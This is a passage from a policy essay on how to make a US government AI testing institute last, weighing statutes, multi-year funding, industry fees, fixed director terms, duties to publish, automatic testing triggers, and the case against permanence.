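OpenAI's March 2025 proposals for a reimagined institute included testing foreign models for back doors and "malign influence", and setting standards for national security risks. When Lutnick renamed the institute less than three months later, its new tasks included assessing foreign models for back doors and "malign foreign influence". The match doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote the mandate, because DeepSeek's success that January had made many people in Washington anxious about Chinese AI. But OpenAI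 had described a version of the institute that suited both the company and the new administration, and the institute survived in roughly that form.

In a later example, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) called for a stronger centre and said that Trump had already strengthened it. The article appeared in July 2026, five weeks after the halt in publication became known, but did not mention the halt. It makes sense for a company to support more money for the people who test its products while staying quiet about their reports.

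Another part of OpenAI's plan would give companies a larger stake in the institute. Federal agencies would refuse to buy products for sensitive work if they relied on unevaluated frontier models. Tested developers would then have an advantage over untested ones, and would lose it if the institute closed. That could make the institute very durable. The rule would also make a government evaluation commercially valuable, which would increase the pressure on testers to be quick and lenient.

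Company support doesn't always keep an institute from publishing, however. The British institute depends on the same developers for access, yet it has published regularly. Anthropic (2026) proposes letting outside evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer, with limits mainly to protect confidential information. Officials, not companies, ordered the American halt. A fairer conclusion is that companies will defend testing and access to the testers, but someone else has to defend publication and any power to act on the results.

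### Ways to make an institution last

**A statute** would prevent a president from abolishing the American institute without Congress. Kratsios has supported one. MeriTalk reported that at a hearing in January 2026 he agreed with Jay Obernolte, who thought it unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". But one House bill would have NIST establish the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor, so Congress could still decline to fund it. Supporters would also have to trade something for votes. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a draft that tied the institute's legal status to a block on state laws. A voluntary testing body would not be worth giving up reporting duties that are already in force.

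Legislators also tend to add tasks faster than they add funding. The House Science Committee expanded its bill on the institute to include work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI that carries out AI research, but left the authorised funding unchanged. Transformer attributed this to a rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

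**Multi-year funding** gives opponents fewer chances to cut a budget quietly. Britain's 2025 settlement committed money for several years. The American institute, meanwhile, had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brought its 2026 funding to about $15 million, Transformer reported. A draft law would authorise $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The drawback of committing money years ahead is that legislators give up some control over an office whose needs nobody can predict.

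**Fees** would reduce an institute's dependence on the legislature. American drug companies have helped pay for government reviews of their products since 1992, under an arrangement Congress renews every five years. In exchange, the companies get a say in how fast the reviews are. AI has far fewer companies to charge, so a quarrel with one or two could damage the budget. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund for independent evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the developer it judges. Such a fund could also help pay for a public institute, provided the companies could not withhold their contributions.

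**A fixed term for the director** would by itself be weak protection against another tenure as short as Collin Burns's four days. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey before the end of his fourth year. Congress can try to limit the grounds for dismissal, though in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the head of the consumer finance agency. The Court might rule differently for a testing office with no power over companies. A term would at least make an early dismissal look abnormal, but it could also keep a poor director in the job too long.

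**A duty to publish** would have helped most in June 2026. It would need stricter wording than the AI Action Plan, which told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models only "as appropriate" and so left the decision to officials. A better law would require a summary of every evaluation by a set date, with a confidential version for congressional committees if the details were dangerous. OpenAI's plan offers a useful alternative in which developers must publish the findings and explain how they responded. Companies would then still have to publish even if an official silenced the institute. The drawback is that developers may cooperate less freely, especially while testing is voluntary. In October 2025 Lehane asked for sensitive technical data to be exempt from public records requests, and some such exemption is probably necessary.

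**Automatic triggers** impose a duty without anyone in government having to decide when. For example, a model that passes a certain level of ability would have to be tested before release. The duty applies even if officials have lost interest, but a badly chosen trigger will catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

The default when the government fails to act matters just as much. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if the institute ran out of time, even for lack of staff. A hostile administration could therefore end compulsory testing by underfunding the institute, without changing the law. The opposite default would hold a model back until testing was finished, but an understaffed or vindictive office could then block a product indefinitely. A compromise would let the developer hire a certified outside tester when the institute is late. The test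 would still take place, and the government would gain nothing by delaying it.

### The case against making them permanent

Anyone who designs a lasting AI institution today is likely to get important things wrong. Anthropic's framework describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young. The EU may already have made a mistake by exempting laboratory testing. If legislators make early choices hard to change, they may protect mistakes along with the institution. In October 2025 Lehane wanted any new federal rules to have regular reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

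The best reply is to separate the institution from its technical rules. Congress could create a permanent testing body with a permanent duty to publish, while leaving thresholds and test methods to regulations that officials must review every year. Anthropic proposes a yearly review of which developers the rules cover. Sunset clauses are a riskier way to get the same flexibility. If a law came up for renewal in a year like 2025, it could lapse because nobody had time for it. A compulsory review that leaves the old rule in place until someone changes it would be safer, though bad rules would last longer.

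A harder objection is that a permanent but weak institute could be worse than none. Writing it into law would secure its staff's jobs without obliging anyone to listen to them, and people may assume that someone is checking the models even though the office can be refused access, overruled or ignored. This has already partly happened. Before the administration restricted Mythos and Fable in 2026, the American testers had apparently examined the technology, but Transformer found that their work seemed to have had little influence on the decision. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders fought over it instead.

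But closing a weak institute would disperse the staff and methods that a stronger one would need, and the next government to become frightened of AI would have to start again from nothing, as Congress more or less did after it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Publishing what the testers were not allowed to see, how long they had, and whether the developer fixed what they found would be a better way to prevent false reassurance. An institute that had to disclose those things would be hard to maintain just for appearances, because every report would show how much checking it had done.
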